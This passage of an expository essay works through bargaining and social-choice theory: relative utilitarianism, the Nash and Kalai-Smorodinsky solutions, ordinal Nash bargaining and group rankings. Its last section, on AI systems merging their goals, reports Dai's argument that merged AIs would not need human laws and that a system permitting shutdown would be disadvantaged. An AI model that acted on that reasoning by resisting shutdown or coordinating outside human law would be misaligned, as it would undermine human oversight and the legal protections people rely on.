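One price gives the higher total surplus. But moving from separate prices to one price cuts students' surplus from 0.25 to 0.06 of the most they could get, and raises adults' only from 0.25 to 0.33. When production costs nothing, as in this example, the version based on all possible options therefore favours separate prices if the groups are equally large, and continues to do so until students make up less than about 29% of buyers. The menu-based version would switch to one price as soon as adults were in the majority.

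Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu-based version for bargaining, where a fair share should depend on what the members can achieve together and not on options they would never accept. For policy they prefer the other version, because governments often face a series of yes-or-no decisions and should make them consistently. They advise against choosing the context to suit each case, since a planner who did so could justify almost any choice.

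A different weakening of Arrow's condition also leads to relative utilitarianism. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) describes a 1999 theorem by Dhillon and Mertens in which the group's ranking must not depend on preferences over redundant options, meaning those that everyone finds exactly as good as something else available. The paper also gives an example in which Arrow's own condition seems too strict. Two members have utilities of (1, 0) for one option, (0, 1) for another and $(\alpha, \alpha)$ for a compromise. Arrow's condition requires the group to give the compromise the same rank for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, although it would be reasonable to rank it last when $\alpha$ is near 0 and first when $\alpha$ is near 1.

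Brandl extends the theorem to members who disagree about probabilities. The group then averages their beliefs and adds up their scaled utilities. If Ann is 90% sure of rain and Bob is 90% sure of a dry day, the group gives rain a 50% chance. So if Ann and Bob both want a bet only because they disagree about the weather, the group can reject it.

### Three solutions on one curve

Peitler and Schlag compare relative utilitarianism with the two standard bargaining solutions on the curve

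$$u_1 = 1 - a, \qquad u_2 = a^{0.4},$$

with disagreement at (0, 0). We can think of $a$ as Bob's share of a divisible prize. Ann values every part of the prize equally, while each further part is worth less to Bob than the one before. Both get a utility of 1 from the whole prize, so no rescaling is necessary.

| Solution | Bob's share | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
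| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.308 | 0.428 |
| Nash | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 1.320 | 0.433 |
| Relative utilitarian | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 1.326 | 0.425 |

If we draw a rectangle with opposite corners at the disagreement point and a point on the curve, the Nash solution maximises the rectangle's area, relative utilitarianism maximises its perimeter, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution makes it a square.

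The slope of the curve explains the order. At the Kalai-Smorodinsky point, moving along the curve in Ann's favour means that Bob loses about 0.76 units for each unit Ann gains. Relative utilitarianism continues in that direction until Bob loses 1 unit for each unit Ann gains. The Nash solution stops earlier, at 0.85, because it compares percentage gains and losses, and the same loss is a larger percentage of Bob's lower utility. The sums in the table differ by less than 2%, but Bob's share of the prize under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is more than 1.5 times his share under relative utilitarianism.

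### A new option can change the choice

Menu-based scales have a cost. Suppose disagreement gives (0, 0) and the members can choose between (1, 0.4) and (0.5, 1). Each member's best is 1, so the sums are 1.4 and 1.5, and the second option wins. Now suppose (0, 2) also becomes available. Bob's best rises to 2, which halves all his scaled utilities:

| Option | Sum before | Scaled utilities after | Sum after |
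|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.4) | 1.4 | (1, 0.2) | 1.2 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 |
| (0, 2) | not available | (0, 1) | 1.0 |

The first option now wins. Nobody chooses the new option, yet it reverses the order of the other two. Within each menu the group maximises expected utility, but no single ranking could produce both choices.

The change also lowers Bob's utility from 1 to 0.4, because he has gained an attractive option. Ann has a reason to keep that option available even though it would give her nothing, and Bob has a reason to rule it out. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with lotteries, adding the same option would raise Bob's utility from 0.73 to 1.11, since that solution gives members more when their best possible outcome improves.

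If the group fixes its scales over all possible options, adding options to the menu no longer affects the scales. But the group then has to decide what counts as possible, and members have the same reasons to argue about that. Bob would want the list of possibilities to leave out his wildest hopes, because including them would make everything else he cares about count for less.

### Giving one person the whole dollar

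Relative utilitarianism also permits some very unequal divisions. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing a dollar, and each values every cent equally. Their scaled utilities add up to 1 however they divide it, so the rule permits every division, including giving the whole dollar to Ann.

Peitler acknowledges that this may look unfair, but argues that the rule still gives the members equal consideration, because it can permit giving everything to Ann only if it also permits giving everything to Bob. Since the rule does not require equal results, it can help one member whenever that member gains more than another loses.

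The rule also permits an even split, so a group that likes equality can break the tie that way. But a small change to the options can rule this out. Suppose Bob receives a voucher worth one cent to him if Ann gets the whole dollar. The sum is now 1.01 for that option and lower for every other division or lottery, so the rule must give Ann the dollar and Bob only the voucher. The Nash solution hardly changes, giving Ann an expected utility of 0.505 and Bob 0.5. Peitler's reply explains why the rule isn't biased towards Ann, but it doesn't address an objection to the inequality itself.

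Scaled utilities also give members a reason to exaggerate. In the choice between (1, 0.4) and (0.5, 1), Ann could claim that the second option is worth nothing to her, and the first would win by 1.4 to 1. Peitler designs a procedure that discourages such exaggeration when the arbitrator does not know the members' utilities but the members know each other's.

Each member proposes an option and states a probability for every member, representing how good the option is for that member on the 0-to-1 scale. If all the proposals match, the group adopts the option. If there are two different proposals, the group tests the one with the higher total. Each member in turn can accept or reject the option. If a member rejects it, then with the probability stated for them they get to choose any outcome, and otherwise the group ends in disagreement. If a proposal overstates how good the option is for Bob,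 he does better by rejecting it, so a proposal with inflated probabilities fails the test.

In equilibrium, everyone proposes the same option, which has the highest sum of scaled utilities. No procedure of this kind can produce all the results that relative utilitarianism permits. If giving the whole dollar to Ann and giving it to Bob were both equilibria, there would be another equilibrium in which neither got anything. Peitler's procedure therefore excludes options that leave any member no better off than they would be under disagreement, such as giving one person the whole dollar.

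### Weights from a Nash bargain

The second method divides each member's utility by what they gain in one Nash bargain, instead of by the most they could have gained. Suppose the bargaining set is convex and the members' gains at the Nash point are $g_1$ to $g_n$, all positive. The Nash point then also maximises the weighted sum

$$\frac{u_1}{g_1} + \frac{u_2}{g_2} + \dots + \frac{u_n}{g_n}.$$

This follows from the first step of Nash's proof, which works for any number of members. In units where everyone gains exactly 1 at the Nash point, no reachable point has a higher total gain. If one did, mixing a small chance of it into the Nash point would raise the product of the gains, which the Nash point already maximizes. In the original units, this total is the weighted sum above.

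On the curve from the comparison, Ann gains 0.714 and Bob gains 0.606 at the Nash point, which gives weights of 1.40 for Ann and 1.65 for Bob. Each unit of Bob's utility counts for more because he gains less. With these weights, the weighted sum is 2 at the Nash point, 1.995 at the Kalai-Smorodinsky point and 1.992 at the relative utilitarian point.

Online work on geometric utilitarianism, which ranks options by a weighted product of the members' gains, adds a result in the opposite direction. Take any efficient point $p$ with positive gains, and suppose it maximises a weighted sum with weights $w_i$. Then it also maximises the weighted product $u_1^{\psi_1}\cdots u_n^{\psi_n}$, where the exponent

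$$\psi_i = \frac{w_ip_i}{w_1p_1+\dots+w_np_n}$$

is the share of the weighted total that member $i$ contributes. A short proof uses the fact that a geometric average is never higher than the ordinary average with the same weights:

$$\prod_i\left(\frac{u_i}{p_i}\right)^{\psi_i} \le \sum_i\psi_i\frac{u_i}{p_i} = \frac{\sum_i w_iu_i}{\sum_i w_ip_i} \le 1.$$

The Nash product has equal exponents, so all members must contribute equally to the weighted total, which is why each member's weight is one divided by their gain. The other two solutions on the curve correspond to unequal exponents. Ann's exponent is 0.43 at the Kalai-Smorodinsky point, 0.50 at the Nash point and 0.59 at the relative utilitarian point. For a single problem, we can describe any of the three solutions as a weighted sum or as a weighted product.

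### Curved and straight frontiers

The weighted sum always ranks the Nash point first, but it may rank other points equally high. If the Pareto frontier is strictly curved, there are no such ties. A coin toss between two tied points would have the same weighted sum as either, but it would lie below the frontier, so some other point would be better for both members and have a higher sum than the tied points. On a curve like the one above, an expected-utility group with the right weights therefore chooses the Nash point, and small errors in the weights change its choice only slightly. For example, raising Ann's weight by 1% moves her utility from 0.714 to 0.719.

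When Ann and Bob claim an indivisible item, the frontier is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The Nash point is (0.5, 0.5), so both weights are 2. If Ann gets the item with probability $p$, the weighted sum is

$$2p + 2(1-p) = 2,$$

whatever $p$ is. The fair coin ties with every other lottery and with both sure outcomes. The group may still toss the coin, but it no longer prefers to. If Ann's weight were 1% higher, the group would give her the item outright, and if Bob's were 1% higher, he would get it.

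Straight frontiers are common because, when there are finitely many sure outcomes, allowing lotteries produces a frontier of straight pieces that meet at corners. In the choice between (1, 0.4) and (0.5, 1), the Nash solution selects the first with probability 1/3, for expected utilities of 0.67 and 0.8. The corresponding weights are 1.5 and 1.25, which give both options a weighted sum of 2. Maximising the weighted sum gives the Nash solution uniquely only if that solution is at a corner or on a curved part of the frontier. Otherwise, the group can use the weights to find which outcomes to randomise between, but not the odds.

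Without lotteries, it can be hard to tell from a group's choices whether it multiplies utilities or adds them. Chambers and Echenique (2014), in *On the consistency of data with bargaining theories*, consider an observer who sees how people divide money but does not know their utility functions. If the disagreement point is fixed and symmetric, the observer cannot distinguish the Nash solution from maximising a sum of utilities or maximising the smallest utility. If the members' gains from money are $u_i$, the division with the highest product also has the highest sum of $\log u_i$, so the observer could take the logarithms for the members' utilities. The members' choices among lotteries would show which utilities were right.

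### The next problem

Weights from one bargain may not give Nash's answer in the next. Suppose Ann and Bob divide the prize on the curve, adopt the weights 1.40 and 1.65, and then dispute an indivisible item worth 1 to each. The weighted sum is 1.40 if Ann gets it and 1.65 if Bob does, so Bob is certain to get every such item. A new Nash bargain over each item would give both an even chance, because their gains would be equal, and so would their weights.

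The weights depend on how much each member gained in the first problem, which may have little to do with the second. Suppose the first problem had been a small prize worth 0.1 to Ann and 1 to Bob. A fair coin would give them expected gains of 0.05 and 0.5, and so weights of 20 and 2. If they then chose between a benefit of 0.2 for Ann and one of 1.5 for Bob, the weighted benefits would be 4 and 3, and Ann would win. If they had started with this second problem, the two options would have tied. Ann therefore benefits from setting the weights on a problem she cares little about.

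Members can avoid this by bargaining over all their future problems at once. In the earlier example, a coin toss determines whether a prize is worth more to Ann or to Bob. A Nash bargain before the toss gives each of them an expected 2, so both weights are 1/2. After heads, when the prize is worth 4 to Ann and 2 to Bob, the weighted sum is 2 if Ann gets it and 1 if Bob does. The group therefore gives it to Ann without having to bind itself to the plan.

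Under relative utilitarianism, the group must make the same choice about scope. If it sets its scales before the toss, each member's highest possible expected utility is 3, so the weights are equal and the prize goes to whoever values it more. If it resets the scales after the toss, the most each member can get is the prize itself, so the prize counts equally for both.

Bargaining over everything is demanding because the members have to list the problems they might face and agree on how likely each one is. If an unexpected problem comes up, they can apply the old weights, but they never agreed to use those weights to trade off Ann's gains against Bob's in that problem.

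## What if the members do not maximise expected utility either?

Nearly every result so far assumes that the members satisfy the vNM axioms, even when the group does not. But people often violate independence, for instance when they have Allais's preferences. A member may also be a group itself, such as a married couple bargaining with a landlord. If the couple ranks lotteries by the Nash product, it has no vNM utility function. A theory of bargaining for such members cannot start by multiplying their expected utilities.

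### Objections and counter-objections

Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra (1992), in *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution and Its Extension*, restate Nash's solution without utilities. Their bargaining problem consists of a set of agreements described in physical terms, such as ways to divide a sum of money, a disagreement event, and each member's preferences among lotteries over these. Let $px$ be the lottery that gives agreement $x$ with probability $p$ and disagreement otherwise. An ordinal Nash solution is an agreement $y^*$ that meets two conditions for every agreement $x$ and every probability $p$:

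- If Ann strictly prefers $px$ to $y^*$, then Bob finds $py^*$ at least as good as $x$.
- If Bob strictly prefers $px$ to $y^*$, then Ann finds $py^*$ at least as good as $x$.

We can read this as a negotiation in which Ann objects to $y^*$ by proposing $x$ and holding out for it, even though the talks then break down with probability $1-p$. Bob can counter if he would rather hold out for $y^*$ at the same risk than accept $x$. An agreement is a solution if each member can counter every objection the other makes to it.

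Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing 90 dollars and get nothing if they disagree. Both maximise expected utility, and Ann's utility is the number of dollars she gets, while Bob's is the square root of his. If an equal split is proposed, Ann can object by asking for 54 dollars, leaving Bob 36. She would hold out for this at any risk of breakdown below 16.7%, because $54p$ is greater than 45 when $p$, the probability that talks do not break down, is above 0.833. Bob would hold out for the equal split only if the risk were at most 10.6%. At a risk of 15%, Ann holds out and Bob gives in, so the equal split is not a solution.

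The only solution gives Ann 60 dollars and Bob 30. If Bob objects by asking for an equal split, he would hold out for it at risks below 18.4%, but Ann would hold out for her 60 dollars at any risk up to 25%. Bob gets less because he is more afraid of ending up with nothing.

This is also the division with the highest Nash product. To see why the two definitions agree when members maximise expected utility, set the disagreement utilities to 0, so that $px$ is worth $p$ times the utility of $x$. Ann has an objection to $y$ that Bob cannot counter if

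$$p\,u_A(x) > u_A(y) \quad\text{and}\quad u_B(x) > p\,u_B(y).$$

Multiplying the two inequalities and cancelling $p$ shows that $x$ has a higher product than $y$. An agreement with the highest product therefore faces no such objection.

Conversely, suppose that both members gain from $y$, but $x$ has a higher product. At least one of them prefers $x$, say Ann. The higher product means that

$$\frac{u_A(y)}{u_A(x)} < \frac{u_B(x)}{u_B(y)},$$

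and the left side is less than 1. We can therefore choose a probability between the two sides, which gives Ann an objection that Bob cannot counter. Dagan, Volij and Winter (2001), in *The Time-Preference Nash Solution*, use the same argument for a version in which holding out causes a delay instead of a risk.

### A solution without a group preference

The definition uses only Ann's and Bob's own comparisons, not a ranking of lotteries for the pair. When they both claim an indivisible item, they settle on a fair coin because each can object successfully to any odds that favour the other. If Ann's chance were 60%, for example, Bob could hold out for a fair coin at an 18% risk of no agreement, and Ann would give in. The pair doesn't have to prefer the toss to both of its outcomes, so the agreement itself violates no axiom. The conflict with independence returns if an arbitrator uses the Nash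 product to rank all lotteries for the pair.

A ranking by products can also be read as a ranking by the probability of agreement. Bastianello and LiCalzi (2018), in *The probability to reach an agreement as a foundation for axiomatic bargaining*, imagine a mediator who does not know what the members will accept. If they decide independently, the probability that both accept a proposal is the product of their separate probabilities of accepting it. Suppose each claimant accepts a proposed lottery with a probability equal to their own chance of winning the item. Then both accept a fair coin flip with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, but the probability that both agree to give Ann the item outright is 0, because Bob always refuses.

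This mediator maximises expected utility, assigning 1 to agreement and 0 to failure. Tossing a coin in private and then proposing to give the item to the winner would be useless, since the loser would refuse. The mediator would therefore rather propose a lottery to the members than randomise between proposals.

*The ordinal Nash social welfare function* (Hanany, 2008) constructs a group ranking from the members' attitudes to risk, even if the members violate independence. Like Nakamura and Kaneko, Hanany assumes a worst state common to everyone. The ranking compares the probabilities at which members would exchange one option for a gamble between another option and the worst state.

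### From one coin toss to every bargain

de Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, also describes agreements physically, but assumes that the members maximise expected utility. The reason for the change is that very different economic problems can have identical sets of utilities, and Nash's framework has to treat them alike. De Clippel restates Nash's axioms for lotteries over bundles of goods and adds that preferences between unavailable options must not affect the agreement. With two further conditions, that both members gain and that the solution includes every available lottery they both find as good as a selected one, only the Nash solution remains.

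One step of the proof assumes that when the only outcomes are a prize for Ann, a prize for Bob and disagreement, the members toss a fair coin to choose between the prizes. Suppose we add two outcomes to the division of 90 dollars, one where Ann gets 120 dollars and Bob gets nothing, and one where Bob gets the 120 dollars instead. A fair coin toss between these two outcomes is worth 60 to Ann and $\tfrac12\sqrt{120} = \sqrt{30}$ to Bob, so both find it as good as the 60–30 split.

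Every agreement in this larger problem is as good for both members as some lottery over the two new outcomes and disagreement, so the solution must include such a lottery. By independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the members would still choose that lottery if only those three outcomes were available, so it must be the fair coin. Both members find the 60–30 split equally good, so the solution includes that split too. By IIA again, the split stays in the solution when the two added outcomes are removed. The same construction works for any two-person bargain, but de Clippel has not been able to extend it to members who violate expected utility.

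### Which preferences the ordinal solution covers

The ordinal definition applies to any two members who can rank lotteries, but it does not guarantee that a solution exists. Grant and Kajii (1995), in *A cardinal characterization of the Rubinstein-Safra-Thomson axiomatic bargaining theory*, object that the original theorem covers too few preferences, because its assumptions exclude essentially all the rank-dependent preferences that can explain choices like Allais's. The assumptions also exclude betweenness preferences that can explain such choices. Under betweenness, a mixture of two lotteries always ranks between them.

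Grant and Kajii extend the result to preferences with a "disagreement linear" representation, which some rank-dependent preferences have. A representation $V$ is disagreement linear if $V(px) = pV(x)$, so it has to be linear only when we mix an agreement with disagreement. The proof that uses objections requires only this property.

For example, suppose Bob values money in proportion to its amount but is pessimistic about chances, so that a probability $p$ of getting $y$ dollars is worth $p^2y$ to him. This is a case of Menahem Yaari's dual theory of choice under risk. Taking the square root gives $p\sqrt{y}$, which ranks these lotteries in the same way and is linear in $p$. If Ann maximises expected dollars, the ordinal Nash solution therefore gives this Bob 30 of the 90 dollars, the same as the Bob who maximised the expected square root. The two Bobs differ on other lotteries, such as a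 coin toss between 20 and 40 dollars, which is worth about 29 dollars to the expected-utility Bob and 25 to the pessimistic one.

We could instead multiply Ann's dollars by Bob's, since he values a guaranteed sum at the sum itself. That product is highest at an equal split. *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) applies Nash's formula this way and finds that, when both bargainers are risk-averse, greater risk aversion does not change the division. When both love risk, the one who becomes more risk-loving gets less, the reverse of the usual prediction. So "maximise the product of utilities" is ambiguous outside expected utility. The ordinal definition removes the ambiguity by using each member's willingness to risk disagreement.

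Members who violate expected utility may still bargain as if they maximised it. Volij (2002), in *A Remark on Bargaining and Non-Expected Utility*, studies a game in which players take turns making offers and the talks may break down. If the players are dynamically consistent, their behaviour is indistinguishable from that of expected-utility maximisers.

The ordinal solution may need to be replaced when preferences are more general or there are more members. In *Bargaining and boldness*, Burgos, Grant and Kajii propose an agreement at which everyone is equally willing to risk disagreement for a small improvement. For risk-averse members with rank-dependent preferences, this agreement maximises a Nash product whose unequal exponents depend on how much each member values certainty. In the product $x_A\sqrt{x_B}$ for the 90 dollars, Bob's exponent is one half because a small risk reduces the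 value of his share twice as fast as it reduces the value of Ann's.

### Two theorems about group rankings

If the group does need its own ranking, it has to combine preferences that may already violate expected utility. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi’s theorem without the sure-thing principle*, proves that this is impossible under conditions close to Harsanyi's. The members face uncertain events, such as the result of a horse race, and may not assign them precise probabilities. Each possible result can lead to a lottery with known odds. Zuber assumes:

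- The members and the group have complete, transitive and continuous rankings, and satisfy independence for lotteries with known odds.
- They also satisfy dominance, and rank an option higher if it is better in some event and no worse in any other.
- Tastes differ enough that, for each member, there are two lotteries between which only that member has a preference.
- The group satisfies strong ex ante Pareto.

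These assumptions can hold only if every member maximises expected utility and they all have the same beliefs. The group must then use a weighted sum.

A small example shows where the conflict comes from. An urn contains red and black balls. Ann and Bob both think the chance of drawing red could be anything from 1/4 to 3/4, and they value each option by its lowest possible expected utility. Under a proposed bet, Ann gets an indivisible item if the ball is red, and Bob gets it if the ball is black. The bet is worth 1/4 to each of them, and tossing a fair coin for the item is worth 1/2 to each, so by Pareto the group must prefer the coin toss.

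When the odds are known, however, Harsanyi's theorem applies and the group adds up weighted utilities. If the weights are equal, giving the item to Ann, giving it to Bob and tossing a coin are all equally good. The result of the bet is as good as the coin toss whichever ball is drawn, so by dominance the group must be indifferent between the two. If the weights are unequal, we can adjust the members' chances under each colour to produce the same contradiction. Ann and Bob hold identical beliefs here, so the problem is not "spurious unanimity".

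McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, reach a positive result from different assumptions. They start with a single ranking of prospects, which are probability distributions over how well a person's life goes. The ranking applies to everyone and allows comparisons between people, so it can tell us whether Ann's prospect is better than Bob's. It has to be transitive but need not satisfy completeness, continuity or independence. They then impose three conditions on the group:

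- Anteriority: if each member faces the same prospect under two lotteries, the group is indifferent between them.
- Reduction to prospects: if two lotteries guarantee that everyone fares equally well, the group ranks them as the individual ranking does.
- Two-stage anonymity: swapping the members' positions in one part of a mixture makes no difference.

Exactly one group ranking satisfies these conditions. It ranks lotteries by the prospect of someone with an equal chance of being each member. For two members, Ann and Bob, the proof mixes a lottery half and half with a copy in which they have swapped places. By two-stage anonymity, the mixture is as good as the original lottery. Both members face the same averaged prospect in the mixture, so by anteriority it is as good as a lottery in which they share that prospect and always fare equally well. Reduction to prospects then determines how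 that last lottery ranks.

Giving up independence does not by itself allow a group to favour fair chances. A group that ranks options by its members' averaged prospect is always indifferent between tossing a coin for the item and giving it to Ann, because the averaged prospect is an even chance of having the item in both cases.

The group can also violate ex ante Pareto. Suppose everyone is as pessimistic as Bob was earlier, and values a gamble that pays 100 dollars with probability $p$ and $x$ dollars otherwise at $x + p^2(100-x)$. Bob has 100 dollars for certain. Ann can have 30 dollars or an even chance of 100, and she prefers the 30 because the gamble is worth only 25 to her. For the group, the sure option amounts to an even chance of 30 or 100 dollars, worth 47.5, and the gamble amounts to a 3/4 chance of 100, worth 56.25. The group therefore prefers that Ann gamble, although she would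 rather not and Bob is unaffected.

| | Zuber | McCarthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Members' preferences | Sufficiently different tastes | One ranking of prospects for everyone |
| Independence for known odds | Assumed | Not assumed |
| Strong ex ante Pareto | Assumed | Not assumed |
| Dominance for the group | Assumed | Not assumed |
| Result | Members must maximise expected utility | Any individual ranking is allowed |

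The theorems are consistent because the group in the second one may override its members' unanimous preferences. McCarthy and colleagues show that a strong version of Pareto essentially restores independence and makes the group add up utilities. A dominance condition on the group's ranking does the same under some common background assumptions. Zuber notes that dropping dominance also avoids the impossibility, as in the ex ante approach of Diamond and of Epstein and Segal, but this brings back the problem of dynamic consistency.

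### A pair that bargains with a third member

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat all claim an indivisible item, which nobody gets if they fail to agree. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be their chances of getting it. In three-way bargaining, the Nash solution maximises $abc$ and gives each a 1/3 chance.

Now let Ann and Bob form a pair that ranks lotteries by the product $ab$ and bargains with Cat as a single member. If the talks succeed only with probability $p$, Ann's and Bob's chances both shrink by that factor, and the pair's score becomes $p^2ab$. Its square root, $p\sqrt{ab}$, gives the same ranking and is linear in $p$. The ordinal Nash solution therefore maximises

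$$\sqrt{ab}\,c.$$

For any given $c$, the pair does best by splitting the remaining chance equally. The expression then equals $\tfrac12(1-c)c$, which is highest when $c$ is 1/2.

| Arrangement | Ann | Bob | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three bargain together | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Ann and Bob form a pair | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Bob and Cat form a pair | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

If the pair and Cat considered equal thirds, Cat could object by asking for 1/2. She would hold out for it whenever $p$ is above 2/3. The pair would hold out for thirds only if $p^2/9$ were at least 1/16, meaning $p$ is at least 3/4. At $p = 0.7$, Cat holds out and the pair gives in.

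Multiplying the pair's score $ab$ by Cat's chance would have given equal thirds, but that treats the score as an expected utility. An agent with that utility would value a probability $p$ of an agreement at $p\,ab$. The pair values that chance at only $p^2ab$, so it is less willing to risk a breakdown.

Ann and Bob would lose just as much in total if their pair maximised expected utility. If the pair ranked lotteries by the sum $a+b$, the solution would maximise $(a+b)c$. Cat would still get 1/2, though Ann and Bob could divide the other half in any way. Cat gains because two people now count as one bargainer, and the product only ensures that those two share equally.

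With more layers, the shares become more uneven. If the pair and Cat form a group that ranks lotteries by $\sqrt{ab}\,c$, and that group then bargains with Dan, Dan gets 1/2, Cat gets 1/4, and Ann and Bob get 1/8 each. If the four people instead formed two pairs that bargained with each other, each person would get 1/4.

These calculations rely on everyone getting nothing if the talks break down. Suppose instead that a breakdown with Cat leaves Ann and Bob with gains of 1 and 3 over having no agreement between themselves. The pair is then indifferent between gains of (2, 4) for certain and a 5/6 chance of (3, 3) with breakdown otherwise, since both score 8. If we halve both probabilities of success, the scores become 5.25 and 5.5, so the pair prefers the second option. No disagreement-linear formula fits this ranking, and we cannot find the ordinal solution by maximising a product in the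 same way.

In the original case, the members can undo the effect of pairing by giving the pair twice Cat's bargaining weight. The solution then maximises $(\sqrt{ab})^2c = abc$, and each member gets 1/3 again.

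## Would AI systems that merge their goals maximise expected utility?

When Ann and Bob bargain, they remain two people with separate preferences. Two AI systems could instead replace themselves with a single new system. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compares them to two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to negotiate, enforce contracts and cope with not knowing what the other side knows. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but must then keep their managers and staff working in the merged firm's interests. AI systems could avoid both kinds of problem by building a third system that maximises a weighted average of their utilities and giving it everything they own. They would have to check the new system only once, while building it.

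Dai concluded that any society of AI systems might merge into a single system. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* describes two consequences. Systems that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans could not rely on being protected by the same laws. And a system that lets humans shut it down may be unable to merge with one that doesn't, and would then be at a disadvantage.

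Two months after proposing the idea, Dai found cases in which it fails.

### Paperclips and staples

*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) gives an example in which one AI system wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both could fail, for instance if they fought a destructive war or each converted half the universe.

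Suppose each system has a 20% chance of success without a merger, and a merged successor would have an 80% chance with paperclips or a 79% chance with staples. If they merge with equal weights, the successor pursues only paperclips, because they have the higher chance of success.

| | Paperclip system expects | Staple system expects |
|---|---|---|
| No merger | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Merger with equal weights | 0.80 | 0 |
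| Merger after a coin toss between the goals | 0.40 | 0.395 |

The staple system refuses to merge with equal weights, because it would give up its 20% chance for nothing. If staples were slightly more likely to succeed, the paperclip system would refuse instead. Changing the weights doesn't help, because raising the staple system's weight by about 1.3% makes the two goals tie, and raising it any further leaves the paperclip system with nothing. Both systems would accept the coin toss, but no successor that maximises expected utility can rank the toss above both goals. Dai inferred from this that we shouldn't expect AI systems to conform to standard decision theory.

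The two systems can get around this by tossing a coin that neither can rig, then building a paperclip maximiser if it lands heads and a staple maximiser if it lands tails. Either successor maximises expected utility. Only the pair strictly prefers to randomise, when it compares possible mergers.

The loser of the toss might refuse to hand over its resources. To prevent this, both could first give their resources to a machine that tosses the coin and then adopts the winning goal. Until the toss, this machine would not behave like an expected-utility maximiser with fixed weights. If it learned that the paperclip goal had become much more likely to succeed, it would toss the coin anyway.

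### Bargaining over the weights

If their goals allow a compromise, the systems can merge without tossing a coin. Suppose there are two systems, and each one's utility is the square root of its share of the universe. An equal division gives each a utility of 0.71, while a coin toss for the whole universe gives each an expected utility of 0.5. A successor that maximises the sum of their utilities, weighted equally, divides the universe equally.

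A policy is a complete plan for how the successor will respond to whatever it observes. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves that a policy maximises some weighted sum of the two sides' expected utilities if and only if no other policy is better for both. The proof assumes the successor can choose at random between policies before it starts, which makes the set of reachable expected utilities convex.

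An efficient merger can therefore always use a weighted sum. On a curved frontier, the two systems can agree on weights and build the corresponding expected-utility maximiser. In the paperclip example, the frontier is straight because the systems' best options are one goal, the other, or a lottery between them. They therefore still need a coin to break the tie.

### Weights that shift with the evidence

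In Dai's other example, two AI systems find a safe with a combination lock. They can try combinations the next day for a dollar each. Each system values the contents at 3 and the best alternative use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure of its guess at the combination, but their guesses differ because they started from different beliefs.

If they stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If they merge and average their beliefs, the successor gives each guess a probability of 45%. Trying either one has an expected value of only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, so the successor keeps the money and tries neither. Each original system thinks this wastes an excellent chance, so both refuse to merge.

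An outsider might agree with the successor. If only the system that opens the safe gets its contents, the two tries together gain at most 3 and use up money worth 4. Both systems want to try only because they disagree, like Ann and Bob when they bet on the weather. But each decides whether to merge using its own beliefs, so the outsider's view gives neither a reason to accept.

Critch works out what an efficient successor has to do when beliefs differ. A policy is efficient if and only if there are starting weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ such that, after any sequence of observations $o$ and past actions $a$, the successor's next action maximises

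$$w_1P_1(o\mid a)\,E_1[U_1\mid o,a] + w_2P_2(o\mid a)\,E_2[U_2\mid o,a].$$

Here $P_1(o\mid a)$ is the probability side 1 originally gave these observations, given the successor's actions, and $E_1$ is the expected value under side 1's own beliefs. The successor judges each side's prospective gains by that side's own beliefs, and it gives more weight to the side that predicted the observations better. In the safe example, it would try both guesses. If the two sides have the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel out and the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

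Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate the theorem with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Suppose the starting weights are equal and the cake turns out to be red. Leaving out the common factor of one half, the robot compares:

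| Division | Alice's term | Bob's term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 0.9 × 30 | 0 | 27 |
| Half each | 0.9 × 20 | 0.1 × 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 0 | 0.1 × 30 | 3 |

So Alice gets the cake if it is red, and Bob gets it if it is green. Before they see the cake, each expects 27 from this policy, compared with 20 from an equal division. Fixed weights can't achieve this. If Alice has more than two thirds of the weight, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour. If she has less than one third, Bob does. In between, the robot always divides the cake equally. Even at exactly two thirds, where giving Alice everything ties with an equal division, Bob never gets more than half.

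The policy works like a bet, and Alice and Bob both expect to gain from it only if they disagree enough. If Alice thought red 60% likely and Bob 40%, the weights after a red cake would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would still divide it equally. But each new piece of evidence multiplies a person's weight by the probability they gave it. Suppose the robot saw two independent signals before dividing the cake, and Alice and Bob had these same beliefs about each one. After two reds the weights would be 0.36 and 0.16, so Alice would have 69% of the total and get the whole cake. Each of them would expect 20.4 from this policy, slightly more than from always dividing equally.

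In a formal sense, such a robot does maximise expected utility. Critch shows that its policy is optimal for an agent that believes a hidden coin toss has decided both whose beliefs about the world are right and whose utility function is the correct one to pursue. The agent updates its beliefs about this toss by Bayes' rule. But no such toss exists, and Critch calls the interpretation "a bit unnatural". If the robot's utility could depend only on who gets the cake, it would never strictly prefer to treat red and green cakes differently.

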